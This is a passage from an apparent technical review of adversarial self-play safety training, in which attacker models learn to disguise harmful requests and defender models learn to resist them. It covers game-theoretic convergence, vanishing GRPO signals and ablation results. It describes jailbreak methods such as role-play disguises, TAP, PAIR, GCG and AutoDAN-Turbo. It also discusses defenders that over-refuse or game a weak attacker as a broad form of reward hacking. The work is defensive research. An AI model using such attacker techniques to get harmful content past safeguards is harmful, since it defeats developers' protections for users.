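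### When the game is not zero-sum

The cross terms in the $xy$ game cancelled because one player's gain was the other's loss. Without that, gradient steps can push players away from an equilibrium even when they start close to it. As an invented example, suppose the first player minimises $\tfrac12x^2+2xy$ and the second minimises $\tfrac12y^2+2xy$. The point $(0,0)$ is an equilibrium, since either player would raise its own objective by moving while the other stayed put. With gradient steps of size 0.1, the sum $x+y$ shrinks by 30 percent per step, but the difference $x-y$ grows by 10 percent per step, so the players move away from the equilibrium unless $x$ and $y$ start out exactly equal.

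*Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) proves that the same thing happens in the linear-quadratic game, a standard test case from control theory. Several players steer one system whose state changes linearly. Each player sets its action to a fixed linear function of the state and incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the state and of its own effort. The theorem assumes that the starting states vary in every direction and that at least one player can keep the system stable.

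Under these assumptions, every point where all the players' gradients are zero is a Nash equilibrium, so if gradient training converges to a point, that point is an equilibrium. But some equilibria are saddles of the joint dynamics, attracting in some directions and repelling in others. If the players start at random near a saddle and take small steps, the probability that they converge to it is zero.

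To see how common such equilibria are, Mazumdar and colleagues drew 1,000 random two-player systems at each of many cost settings. The share with a repelling equilibrium ranged from zero to 25 percent across settings. They then ran policy gradient in two of these games, starting the players close to the equilibrium. In both, the players moved away and ended up on a closed loop. The time average of their strategies didn't match the equilibrium either.

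These cycles can occur at any step size, however small. According to Mazumdar and colleagues, they can also occur when unbiased estimates replace exact gradients.

In zero-sum linear-quadratic games, no equilibrium can be a saddle of this kind, and gradient training that starts near an equilibrium and takes small steps always converges. Paulus and colleagues gave up this local guarantee when they chose payoffs for AdvGame that aren't zero-sum. Nobody knows how often language-model payoffs produce repelling equilibria. The 25 percent figure reflects how the researchers drew their random systems and doesn't apply to other games.

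### Where training starts

Local convergence doesn't help much if the two models start far from any equilibrium. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem in a zero-sum linear-quadratic game between a controller and an adversary that disturbs the controlled system. Robotics researchers had already been training controllers against adversaries for some years, alternating updates between the two.

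Their example has one dimension. At every time step the state is multiplied by

$$2.7+0.45K+0.15L,$$

where $K$ is the controller's single parameter and $L$ the adversary's. The system is stable if this multiplier lies between −1 and 1. With $K=-4.6$ and no adversary it is 0.63, which looks like a sensible place to begin. But when the adversary trains against that controller, it pushes the system into instability, even with steps of size $10^{-10}$, because its problem has no finite solution.

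A better starting point, $K=-6.6$, also failed, but for a different reason. The adversary found a best response at $L=-2.56$, and the system stayed stable. The controller then trained against this frozen adversary and made the system unstable. The cost function subtracts the adversary's effort from the controller's cost, and this adversary exerts so much effort that the controller can lower its cost by letting the state grow. A best response to one opponent can therefore be a poor strategy in the game as a whole.

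Zhang and colleagues proved that training the adversary to its full best response before each small controller step avoids both failures, provided the initial controller satisfies a robust-stability condition. This condition roughly means that the controller keeps the system under control even against the worst disturbance. Under these conditions, the error falls in proportion to $1/N$ after $N$ controller steps, and the system stays stable throughout. In simulations, updating both sides at once with equal steps also usually worked from such a start, but some schedules with several adversary steps per controller step still failed.

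Language-model training can't diverge in quite this way, because a judge's scores are bounded. The nearest equivalent is when the attacker is so much stronger than the defender that every defender answer in a GRPO group fails, which leaves all advantages at zero. An alternating schedule that trains each side to near-perfection in its turn resembles the schedule that failed here, while one that follows a long attacker turn with a short defender turn resembles the one that converged.

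### Two learning rates

Training the attacker to a full best response before every defender step takes a lot of compute. It takes less compute to let both sides learn continuously but make one learn much faster, so that it is always close to its best response.

Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this works in zero-sum games with finitely many states and actions. Each player sees only the state, its own actions and its own rewards, and must give every action at least a small probability. Let the defender be the slow player, with policy $\pi_i$ in episode $i$, and let $L(\pi,\rho)$ be its expected loss against attacker $\rho$. For any target error $\epsilon$, suitable learning rates give

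$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{\rho}L(\pi_i,\rho)\Big]-\min_{\pi}\max_{\rho}L(\pi,\rho)\le\epsilon.$$

The first term is the defender's loss against the worst possible attacker, averaged over training. The second is the lowest worst-case loss any defender could achieve. The number of episodes required is polynomial in $1/\epsilon$, the numbers of states and actions, and a measure of how hard the relevant states are to reach.

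The guarantee covers only the slow player, so a developer who cares about the defender should make it learn more slowly than the attacker. The guarantee also applies only to a checkpoint picked at random from the run. On average, no more than half of the checkpoints can miss the optimum by more than $2\epsilon$, but the last checkpoint may be one of them.

The proof uses tiny learning rates, with the slow one scaling as $\epsilon^{10.5}$ and the fast one as $\epsilon^{6}$. For a target error of $\epsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constant factors, the attacker would learn about 32,000 times as fast as the defender. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise these exponents, so the useful lesson is that the attacker learns faster, not how much faster. For AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues report a single learning rate of one millionth.

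Daskalakis and colleagues recount that Anne Condon found the same asymmetry in 1990. Two players who both switch to best responses in every round can cycle forever, but the process converges if one improves step by step while the other best-responds. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) also makes one player the leader. If the leader takes natural-gradient steps, which rescale the gradient to suit the policy, the method reaches the equilibrium from any starting policy that stabilises the system.

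It is harder to determine whether the last iterate converges at equal learning rates. Daskalakis and colleagues tried extragradient on one of the simplest games of this type, with a single state and a payoff equal to the ratio of two bilinear functions. It converged in their experiments, but the condition that the usual proofs rely on fails in that game, and in 2021 they knew of no method with a last-iterate guarantee for it, even with exact gradients. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) covers an even simpler class, single-round zero-sum games in which players see sampled payoffs and each other's moves. Theorists are still working out the best achievable convergence rates for these games. A developer who logs both models' outputs and the judge's scores has the same kind of information as these players.

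### Mirror descent and Nash-MD

Another family of methods changes the form of the update. Mirror descent, in the version used for policies, multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends on how well the answer did:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta q_t(y)}$$

Here $q_t(y)$ is the score of answer $y$ against the current opponent. In a zero-sum game, the average of these policies approaches an equilibrium, but the individual policies can keep cycling.

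Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, changed the opponent to make the last policy converge. In their game two policies answer the same prompt and a preference model estimates which answer people would prefer. If one policy wins with probability $P$, the other wins with probability $1-P$, so the game is constant-sum. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the current policy against a blend of itself and the reference model:

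$$\pi_t^{\alpha}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}$$

The new policy starts from the blend and shifts toward answers that beat the blend. If the current policy gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference gives them 0.5 each, the blend with $\alpha=0.5$ gives them 0.75 and 0.25. Each round thus includes a small pull toward the reference, which has the same effect as the pull in the $xy$ game. The method needs only two models in memory, whereas averaging would require all the past policies.

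Munos and colleagues proved that the last policy converges to the unique equilibrium of the KL-penalised game, with an error that falls as $1/T$. The proof covers tabular policies, which have a separate adjustable probability for every answer to every prompt. They also give policy-gradient versions for neural networks, one of which uses an EMA model as the opponent. They tested these versions on text summarisation but did not prove that they converge.

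Later papers extend the last-iterate results. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) proves the same $1/T$ rate for a related update and notes that a developer can then use the final policy instead of a mixture of all the policies from training. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) covers zero-sum games with KL penalties and learning from stored data, using step sizes that shrink roughly as $1/t$. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) handles games with several moves, where the optimisation error falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$, and leaves applications to language models for future work.

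The newest convergence results still depend on conditions. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) guarantees last-iterate convergence only if the step size suits the particular game. It also suggests that exponentially fast convergence in general requires a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy as well as one for moving away from the reference. GRPO's clipping limits each update in a loosely similar way, but none of these proofs covers it. According to *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026), no general convergence guarantee exists for alignment games with three or more players, which may matter for systems that train a defender against a population of attackers. For those games, the paper proves that if gradient ascent converges, it has reached an equilibrium.

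One variant of AdvGame borrows indirectly from Nash-MD. The defender's answers compete with each other, as in the game that Munos and colleagues studied, and the attacker's rewrites also compete with each other. Both contests have the symmetric form that the theory requires, but the derivation assumes that the opposing role is already at its equilibrium. Paulus and colleagues don't know that equilibrium, so they use the opponent's current policy as their best guess. The payoffs of both contests therefore change during training, and the Nash-MD theorem no longer applies.

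### AdvGame's argument for a unique equilibrium

Paulus and colleagues also give a short argument that AdvGame has exactly one Nash equilibrium. If it applied to the models they train, it would be a strong reason to expect stable training.

It begins with a tabular defender that knows the seed $s$ and its class $c$, harmful or benign. Changing such a defender's answers to one prompt has no effect on its answers to any other, so its problem splits into a separate problem for each prompt. Within each of these, the expected reward is linear in the probabilities and the KL penalty is strictly convex. The total therefore has a single peak, which a formula gives directly:

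$$\pi^*(y\mid c,s,x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(c,s,x,y)/\beta}$$

The attacker does not appear in this formula because it affects how often each prompt comes up, but not the best answer to it. Given this defender policy, the attacker's problem splits by seed in the same way and also has a single optimum. The two optimal policies together form the equilibrium.

AdvGame's setting of $\beta=0.1$ shifts this defender strongly toward higher-reward answers. In a hypothetical case where a safe answer earns 1 and a harmful one earns 0, the formula multiplies the odds of a safe answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the reference model answers a prompt safely 1 percent of the time, the defender would do so 99.5 percent of the time.

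Paulus and colleagues note that the ideal policy depends on the seed, but the defender they train sees only the attacker's rewrite, $x$, and has to infer the seed and its class from it. If the defender did not have to infer them, it would learn the one best response to every prompt. The attacker would then face a fixed target, and the two could not chase each other forever.

The consequences go further than a loss of accuracy. Many questions, for example about the dose at which a medicine becomes dangerous, could come from a harmful seed or from a benign one. The best a defender can do with such a prompt is to weigh the possibilities:

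$$\pi^{\rho}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\Big(\frac1\beta\sum_{c,s}P_\rho(c,s\mid x)\,R(c,s,x,y)\Big)$$

The weight $P_\rho(c,s\mid x)$ is the probability that prompt $x$ came from seed $s$ of class $c$. It depends on which seeds the attacker turns into $x$, so the best answer to a prompt changes when the attacker's behavior changes.

A small invented example shows that this is enough to bring the circling back. Suppose two wordings, A and B, each fit both a harmful seed and a benign one, and the seeds are equally common. The defender earns 1 for refusing the harmful request or answering the benign one and −1 otherwise, and the attacker earns the opposite. Let $u$ be the probability that the attacker uses B for the harmful seed minus the probability that it does so for the benign one. Let $v$ be the defender's refusal rate on B minus its refusal rate on A. The defender's average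 score is then $uv$.

This is the $xy$ game again, except that both numbers must stay between −1 and 1. If the defender refuses B more often, the attacker does better by sending its harmful requests as A. The defender then does better by refusing A, and the attacker switches back. KL penalties on both sides can still damp the cycle, as the pull did, if they are strong enough for the step size. The real game may also have a unique equilibrium, but the prompt-by-prompt argument doesn't prove it. Even a proof of uniqueness wouldn't show that gradient steps reach the equilibrium, since the $xy$ game also has exactly one and gradient steps don't reach it without the pull.

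The gap closes when the rewrite still reveals whether its seed was harmful or benign. AdvGame rejects rewrites that abandon the seed's meaning, so the defender can tell harmful from benign for many prompts, and for those prompts the weights $P_\rho$ are all close to 0 or 1. The argument may therefore be nearly right for transparent requests but wrong for ambiguous ones. The attacker's task is to disguise requests, which gives it a strong incentive to make them ambiguous.

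MAGIC leaves it more open whether training settles. Wen and colleagues model a sequential game in which the defender answers every possible prompt as well as it can, and they assume for simplicity that the game's equilibrium is unique. They define the reward as a function of only the prompt and the answer, but the reward they actually use for refusals also depends on whether the original seed was safe, which MAGIC's defender doesn't know either. They consider an exact solution intractable for language models, so they approximate it by alternating GRPO, with the frozen defender in place of the best response.

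### What carries over to large networks

Several assumptions fail when the players are language models. Training can't adjust the probability of each answer separately, so an update that makes a network refuse one prompt also changes its answers to thousands of others. The network's objective is also not concave in its weights, so a point where both gradients are zero may not be an equilibrium, and an average of the weights may not be close to an equilibrium.

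Bounds that grow with the number of actions don't help either, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens. The theorem on two learning rates also requires every action to keep some minimum probability, but a trained model gives almost all of these prompts a probability near zero. AdvGame's runs end after at most 1,000 steps, so a guarantee about long-run behavior may not apply to them.

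Noise in sampled gradients can also keep the players from settling. In the $xy$ game with a pull of 0.1 and steps of 0.1, suppose that each gradient carries random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The players then keep moving around the equilibrium at a typical distance of 0.71, however long the run lasts. Cutting the step size to 0.01 reduces this distance to 0.16, but the players take roughly five times as long to get there. Proofs with noisy gradients therefore tend to use shrinking steps.

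Experiments with small networks suggest some caution about ranking methods by their theorems. *GARIP* also reports a deep reinforcement-learning test on the Coin Game, in which two agents compete to pick up coins. A proxy for exploitability, where lower is better, was −1.72 for naive self-play and −0.04 for fictitious self-play, which trains against an average of past opponents. In theory, fictitious self-play should do better. But the scores varied by 2.22 and 2.84, more than the difference between the two methods, so the test shows no advantage for either.

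The theory is more useful for diagnosing a training run than for guaranteeing that it will settle. Close to an equilibrium, a smooth game behaves much like the toy examples, with some rotation, some pull and some noise, which respond differently to the training settings. Halving both learning rates should shrink swings in the reward curve that come from noise. If the models are circling instead, the swings should stay about as wide but take twice as long. Raising $\beta$ should damp the circling but also keep the defender closer to its original behaviour, a drawback that will show up in a benchmark comparing it with the reference model.

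Speeding up the attacker alone should make the defender's current score a better estimate of its worst-case score, because the attacker would be closer to its best response. Developers could run all three checks on a small model before starting a long run. The last check works only if the attacker can find a good response, and a network trained by policy gradient may converge on a mediocre attack instead.

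## What happens when the attacker is too weak

An attacker that converges on mediocre attacks soon loses almost every exchange, and the defender then learns nothing from most of them. The defender gets a near-perfect training score, but it has only learned to beat one weak opponent.

### How the learning signal vanishes

A GRPO group produces no update when all its answers earn the same reward. Suppose that the reward is a plain yes or no and that an attack succeeds on each answer with probability $p$, independently of the other answers. A group of $G$ answers teaches nothing if the attack fails on all of them or succeeds on all of them, which happens with probability

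$$(1-p)^G+p^G.$$

With eight answers and an attack success rate of 2 percent, this is $0.98^8+0.02^8\approx0.85$, so 85 percent of the groups are wasted. At a success rate of 30 percent it is $0.7^8+0.3^8\approx0.06$. AdvGRPO samples eight answers per group and MAGIC samples four, and smaller groups waste more:

| Attack success rate | Wasted groups, 4 answers | Wasted groups, 8 answers |
|---|---|---|
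| 2% | 92% | 85% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% |
| 30% | 25% | 6% |
| 50% | 13% | 1% |

These figures are best cases, because they assume that every prompt is equally hard. If 60 percent of prompts never succeed and the other 40 percent succeed three times out of four, the average success rate is still 30 percent, but 64 percent of the eight-answer groups are wasted. A developer can log the share of wasted groups and compare it with the formula. If the logged share is much higher, most attacks either nearly always work or nearly always fail.

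The few groups that still contain both safe and harmful answers have a strong effect on the update. When one answer in a group of eight is harmful, GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.65 and each of the seven safe answers +0.38. AdvGRPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch, which partly restores the size of the update but doesn't increase the number of examples it is based on. In a batch with 32 harmful prompts and a 2 percent success rate, only about five groups would provide any information about safety.

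A weak attacker also has little to learn from, so it tends to stay weak. If 2 percent of its rewrites succeed, all eight rewrites fail in 85 percent of its groups, and those groups give it no successful rewrite to compare with the failures. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the defender dominates when both models start untrained, because, they explain, rejecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones.

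Finer rewards reduce the number of ties, but the remaining differences may have little to do with safety. In MAGIC, the defender earns 1.5 points for refusing a harmful request, 0.5 for a safe answer that isn't a refusal, and −1.5 for a harmful answer. Suppose an attack fails completely, and the defender gives three refusals and one safe answer that isn't a refusal. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so that safe answer gets an advantage of −1.73, exactly what a harmful answer would have received in its place. If the attacker never succeeds, the half of the training data made up of harmful requests can only push the defender from careful answers toward flat refusals.

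AdvGame's judge picks the better of two answers, so the defender can learn even when both are safe. It then learns which answer is the better deflection, meaning a safe reply that gives the user related information. This may improve its deflections, but the defender learns nothing about attacks that would have worked.

### A high score against one opponent

In an invented example, an attacker puts 95 percent of its harmful requests into role-play and never uses role-play for harmless ones. A defender that refuses all role-play and answers everything else makes the right choice on 95 percent of the harmful prompts and all the harmless ones. But it has not learned to recognise harm, and an attacker that used any other disguise would succeed every time. GRPO cannot correct this defender because it learns from differences in reward within a group of answers, and the defender treats a given prompt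 the same way in all eight answers, so they all receive the same reward.

Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on how broadly one defines the term. In the broad sense, reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. That happens here, because the developers want a model that is safe against any attacker, and the defender earns a high score by being safe against only one. In the narrower sense, reward hacking means exploiting errors in the scoring. The judge scores every answer it is given correctly, so the defender isn't doing that, and a better judge wouldn't change the result.

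Overfitting is the more exact term, since the defender's performance doesn't carry over from the attacker's prompts to others. Usually, an overfitted model has memorised a limited set of examples. Here, the attacker writes new prompts at every step, and the defender would do just as well on a held-out sample of them, so only prompts from a different source would expose the problem.

The theory behind Self-RedTeam also depends on a capable attacker. Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of their idealised zero-sum game, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. They assume that a harmful answer scores −1 for the defender and that a refusal never scores below zero. If some prompt drew a harmful answer, the attacker could send only that prompt and hold the defender to −1. The defender would then do better by refusing everything, so the pair could not have been at an equilibrium.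 The proof only holds if the attacker can find such a prompt. Against an attacker that is frozen or too weak to find it, the defender can score well without any guarantee that it answers every prompt safely.

MAGIC's results show that a defender can fail far more often against outside attacks than against the attacker it trained with. Wen and colleagues tested their trained 7-billion-parameter defender on 600 harmful requests, each of which an attacker rewrote once. Their trained attacker succeeded 9.0 percent of the time, and an untrained model succeeded 10.5 percent of the time. They also ran outside attack methods on 320 requests from HarmBench. TAP, which searches through a branching tree of rewrites, succeeded on 35.6 percent, and AutoDAN-Turbo, which reuses strategies from earlier attempts, succeeded on 54.7 percent. The outside methods had many tries at each request, which explains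 some of the gap.

AdvGame's attacker is a better guide. Paulus and colleagues gave it ten tries at each HarmBench request, and it succeeded against its own Qwen defender on 11.3 percent of them. TAP succeeded on 10.0 percent, and PAIR, a simpler method that revises a prompt after each failure, on 7.2 percent. GCG succeeded on 25.3 percent, but it uses the defender's weights to build strings of unreadable text, and AdvGame does not train against such strings.

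### Fixed prompts and fixed attackers

Liu and colleagues compared fixed prompts with self-play on five models. Near-perfect training scores proved misleading in this comparison. The table gives attack success rates in percent for the versions that also received supervised training on ordinary conversations.

| Model | WildJailbreak, fixed prompts | WildJailbreak, self-play | DAN, fixed prompts | DAN, self-play |
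|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5 | 53.9 | 32.8 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6 | 48.9 | 21.4 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5 | 37.2 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9 | 21.4 | 23.0 | 23.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 43.2 | 24.0 | 45.2 | 39.6 |

Self-play gives better results on WildJailbreak every time. On DAN, whose jailbreaks come from a different source, it makes almost no difference except for the Llama model that started without refusals. The supervised training may be masking some of self-play's benefit. Without that training, self-play cut the 14-billion-parameter model's DAN rate from 12.2 to 4.0 percent and also helped the two smaller Qwen models, but the standard Llama model's rate rose from 19.7 to 24.6 percent.

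According to the paper's appendix, the attacker in self-play rewrites half of the seeds and the defender receives the other half unchanged. The runs with fixed prompts had no attacker, so their defenders appear to have trained only on plain requests. They were then tested on disguised requests from WildJailbreak. The result is good evidence that a defender needs practice on disguised prompts, but a frozen attacker could have supplied those too.

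AdvGame's ablation comes closer to isolating the effect of the attacker's learning. Paulus and colleagues trained one attacker only to produce correctly formatted output and never rewarded it for a successful jailbreak. It kept rewriting prompts but got no better at it. The table shows attack success rates in percent for the Qwen defender.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
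| None (original model) | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Attacker learns only the format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Attacker learns to jailbreak | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |

Training against an attacker that never improved produced 87 percent of the total reduction in failures on WildJailbreak, 82 percent on DAN and nearly all of it on HarmBench. Training against a learning attacker halved the remaining failures on WildJailbreak and cut those on DAN by about a third. The defender's scores on general tasks were about the same either way. The comparison doesn't include compliance with benign requests, so some of the difference could come from one defender refusing more than the other.

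MAGIC's ablation shows why that matters, because it seems at first to contradict the others. Wen and colleagues trained versions of the same Qwen defender with no attacker, with a frozen attacker, with a base model that had no special training as an attacker, and with the full method. All figures are percentages.

| Attacker in training | WildJailbreak attack success | WildJailbreak benign compliance | XSTest benign compliance |
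|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no safety game | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 |
| None, plain harmful prompts | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 |
| Pre-trained, then frozen | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 |
| Base model | 8.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 |

By attack success alone, the full method is the worst of the four trained versions. But its defender also answers more of the disguised harmless prompts than the other three, so the versions may differ mainly in how cautious they are. Subtracting attack success from benign compliance on WildJailbreak gives a rough check. A model that answers harmful and harmless prompts equally often scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. The original model scores 29 and the version without an attacker 37. The frozen attacker gives 79, the base model 80 and full MAGIC 77. These last three scores are too close to separate with only 250 harmless prompts in the test.

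The weaker attackers left MAGIC's defender more inclined to refuse, but no worse at telling disguised harmful requests from disguised harmless ones. This may be partly because the reward for failed attacks still favors refusal over other safe answers. The full method has a clearer advantage on ordinary prompts. It answers 13 percentage points more of XSTest's harmless requests than the frozen-attacker version. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers to everyday instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's, its win rate is 33.2 percent, against 23.5 percent with the frozen attacker and 28.2 percent for the base model.

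The three ablations suggest that the largest gain comes from having an attacker that disguises prompts at all. Training that attacker to improve brings a smaller gain, which may be fewer successful attacks or fewer needless refusals.

### Warming up the attacker

If the attacker starts out too weak, the obvious remedy is to train it first. Removing a model's refusals is not enough, evidently because a model can be willing to write attacks without being very skilled at it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested attackers against GPT-4.1 on HarmBench. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without its safety training succeeded with 25.5 percent of single-prompt attacks. The ordinary version, given the same kind of instructions, succeeded with 33.0 percent, and with 79.5 percent after AdvGRPO's attacker training.

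AdvGRPO's warm-up trains the attacker against GPT-4.1, a much stronger model than the 7-billion-parameter defender it faces later. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because attackers trained against a relatively strong model also worked better against models not used in their training. An ordinary Qwen attacker succeeded against GPT-4.1 often enough from the start to learn from the results, but their reasoning attacker, Qwen3.5-9B, did not. It had no initial successes on AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests that supplied the training seeds, because it tended to detect the task and censor its own output.

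An attacker that always fails could never start learning from a yes-or-no reward for success alone. AdvGRPO also scores the attacker's prompt on whether it stays on the seed's topic and follows the assigned strategy, and its private reasoning on whether it is concise and committed to the task. These scores differ between attempts even when every attempt fails, so the attacker can still learn. The reasoning attacker stopped censoring itself after about ten steps and later reached 79.1 percent on AdvBench.

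The researchers measured the warm-up's effect on the defender by comparing the three 300-step runs of the full recipe with three runs that skipped the warm-up. The figures are means and standard deviations across each set of three runs, in percent.

| Test | With attacker warm-up | Without |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attack success | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 7.1 ± 1.5 |
| WildJailbreak attack success | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 32.1 ± 16.9 |
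| DAN attack success | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 29.4 ± 6.0 |
| WildGuardTest attack success | 1.9 ± 0.6 | 3.1 ± 2.2 |
| XSTest benign compliance | 95.6 ± 1.8 | 96.9 ± 1.0 |

All four attack rates are higher without the warm-up, but three runs are too few to establish the size of the effect. The gap on WildJailbreak is about as large as its standard error. The standard deviation on WildJailbreak tripled, which is more striking. This may be because an untrained attacker sometimes finds a working strategy early, and the run then goes well, while in other runs it never catches up with the defender. The defender's helpfulness stayed high in every run, so monitoring it would not have revealed that the attacker was too weak.

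Wen and colleagues warmed up MAGIC's attacker with worked examples from SorryBench, which contains 440 unsafe requests and 20 rewrites of each, including role-play, persuasion, technical language, encoding and translation. The benchmark contains only the requests and their rewrites, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a first-person chain of reasoning from each plain request to its rewrite, and they trained the attacker to reproduce both the reasoning and the rewrite. They added 20,000 harmless requests that another model had rewritten to look suspicious, so that the attacker would also learn to provoke needless refusals.

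After this warm-up and the co-training that followed, the attacker succeeded against an untrained Qwen2.5-7B defender 58.0 percent of the time, up from 37.3 percent for the base model. It also improved against models from other families, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, against which its success rate rose from 24.7 to 31.3 percent. These figures don't separate the effect of the warm-up from that of the later reinforcement learning, but Wen and colleagues say that what the attacker discovers is highly sensitive to the supervised examples and to the attacker model's capacity.

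### Does a larger attacker help?

AdvGRPO's main results use a 14-billion-parameter attacker. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the same defender against a 7-billion-parameter attacker instead, also with a warm-up, attacks succeeded more often on all four tests. The success rate rose from 21.2 to 31.7 percent on WildJailbreak and from 4.7 to 8.1 percent on HarmBench, but by less than two points on DAN. On WildJailbreak, halving the attacker's size raised attack success about as much as skipping the warm-up did, although the size comparison uses only one run per size.

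Training against the larger attacker also made the defender more cautious. It complied with 88.8 percent of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, compared with 95.6 percent after training against the smaller attacker. Subtracting attack success from compliance, as before, gives the defender a score of 68 with the larger attacker and 64 with the smaller one, up from 13 for the original model. Most of the difference in attack success between the two defenders on this test is therefore due to a greater readiness to refuse.

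Paulus and colleagues argue that a weak attacker can also cause over-refusal if it is poor at writing harmless prompts that look harmful. During training, their Llama defender's compliance on WildJailbreak fell from 98.8 to 69.9 percent, while their Qwen defender's fell from 100 to 94.4 percent. They attribute the larger drop to the Llama attacker, which they think covered too few kinds of these prompts. They suggest adding varied harmless prompts structured like jailbreaks to the training data.

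The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence is weak. The two runs differ in the defender as well as the attacker, so Llama itself could be more prone to refusing. Paulus and colleagues point to a similar gap in Self-RedTeam, with 72.8 percent for Llama and 98.4 percent for Qwen. But they trained that Llama model themselves from the published code, and Liu and colleagues report 93.6 percent for their own Llama model. A run that paired the Llama defender with the Qwen attacker would settle the question.

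### When the attacker is too strong

The formula for wasted groups gives the same result at an attack success rate of 98 percent as at 2 percent, but the consequences are worse at 98 percent. The defender still has to learn to resist the attack, yet it rarely sees a safe answer that it could learn to prefer. At 2 percent, it already resists almost every time and has little left to learn from the attack.

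Sampling more answers helps. When attacks succeed 98 percent of the time, a group of eight answers contains at least one safe answer about 15 percent of the time. A group of 32 does so about 48 percent of the time, but takes four times as much compute. Partial credit can also help by separating slightly harmful answers from very harmful ones. Self-RedTeam has a simpler safeguard. It leaves some seeds unrewritten, so the defender still gets some plain requests it can succeed on, however good the attacker becomes.

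The danger seems smaller in practice than the formula's symmetry suggests. The defender can usually give a safe answer, because a model with some safety training can refuse almost anything. AdvGRPO's larger attacker had twice as many parameters as its defender and had already practised on GPT-4.1. The defender struggled at first but recovered without training stalling, although it became less compliant with harmless prompts. A defender with no safety training, or one facing attacks over many turns, might not recover so easily.

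Neither AdvGRPO nor MAGIC keeps the attacker and defender matched during training. Their warm-ups set the attacker's initial strength, and the two models then train in turns of fixed length, regardless of which is ahead. A matching curriculum would adjust to the attack success rate, for example by giving the attacker extra steps when too few attacks succeed and the defender extra steps when too many do. If prompts were equally hard, keeping the rate between 10 and 90 percent would mean that at least 57 percent of eight-answer groups provide a training signal.

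## Attacks that narrow and defences that are forgotten

An attacker can also start out strong and then narrow its range of attacks. When one kind of attack works, reinforcement learning makes the attacker use it more, so the defender eventually practises against little else. The defender may then lose its resistance to attacks the attacker has stopped using. Yu and colleagues call these two problems strategy collapse and adversarial forgetting, and they built DACE to counter both.

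### Two definitions

Yu and colleagues sort attacks into a grid of 120 cells, made from 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles such as role-play, slang and technical language. If $p_b$ is the share of the attacker's prompts that fall in cell $b$, the entropy of its choices is $H(p)=-\sum_b p_b\log p_b$. The attacker has collapsed when a few cells hold most of its prompts and

$$\frac{H(p)}{\log 120}<\tau.$$

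The ratio is 1 for an attacker that uses every cell equally and 0 for one that uses a single cell. An attacker that spreads its prompts evenly over 12 cells scores 0.52. The definition does not set a value for the threshold $\tau$, so it does not specify a minimum acceptable ratio.

For forgetting, let $\mathcal H_{t_0}$ be the attacks that succeeded against the defender at step $t_0$, and let $\mathrm{ASR}_t(x)$ be the success rate of attack $x$ against the defender at a later step $t$. The defender has forgotten if

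$$F(t_0,t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal H_{t_0}}\big[\mathrm{ASR}_t(x)-\mathrm{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big]$$

exceeds a chosen tolerance.

This formula can miss forgetting that happens between the two steps it compares. Suppose an attack succeeds 60 percent of the time at step 100, 5 percent at step 150 and 40 percent at step 300. The defender learned to resist the attack and then lost most of that resistance, but $F(100,300)$ is −0.20, which counts as an improvement. Comparing the final rate with the lowest rate in between would reveal the loss.

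### How each problem feeds the other

An attacker that maximises its success rate is not rewarded for varying its attacks. Suppose role-play succeeds 50 percent of the time against a fixed defender and technical language 40 percent. Under the mirror-descent rule described earlier, with a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies the odds in favour of role-play by $e^{0.01}$, so the odds grow 148-fold after 500 updates.

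A KL penalty limits this only if it is strong. In the idealised formula for the best policy under a penalty, the odds settle at $e^{0.1/\beta}$ times their original value. This factor is about 2.7 for $\beta=0.1$, but $e^{100}$ for $\beta=0.001$, the value Yu and colleagues list for DACE and the systems they compare it with.

A defender that learns can interrupt this narrowing. Once it resists role-play, technical language works better and the attacker switches to that. The defender then sees less role-play. In a batch of 64 prompts, half of them harmful, if role-play falls from 30 to 1 percent of the harmful prompts, the defender sees about one such attack every three steps instead of about ten per step. The harmless half still rewards it for answering odd-looking requests, which may weaken its old refusals. When role-play starts working again, the attacker can return to it without either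 model having to discover anything new.

### Evidence that attackers narrow

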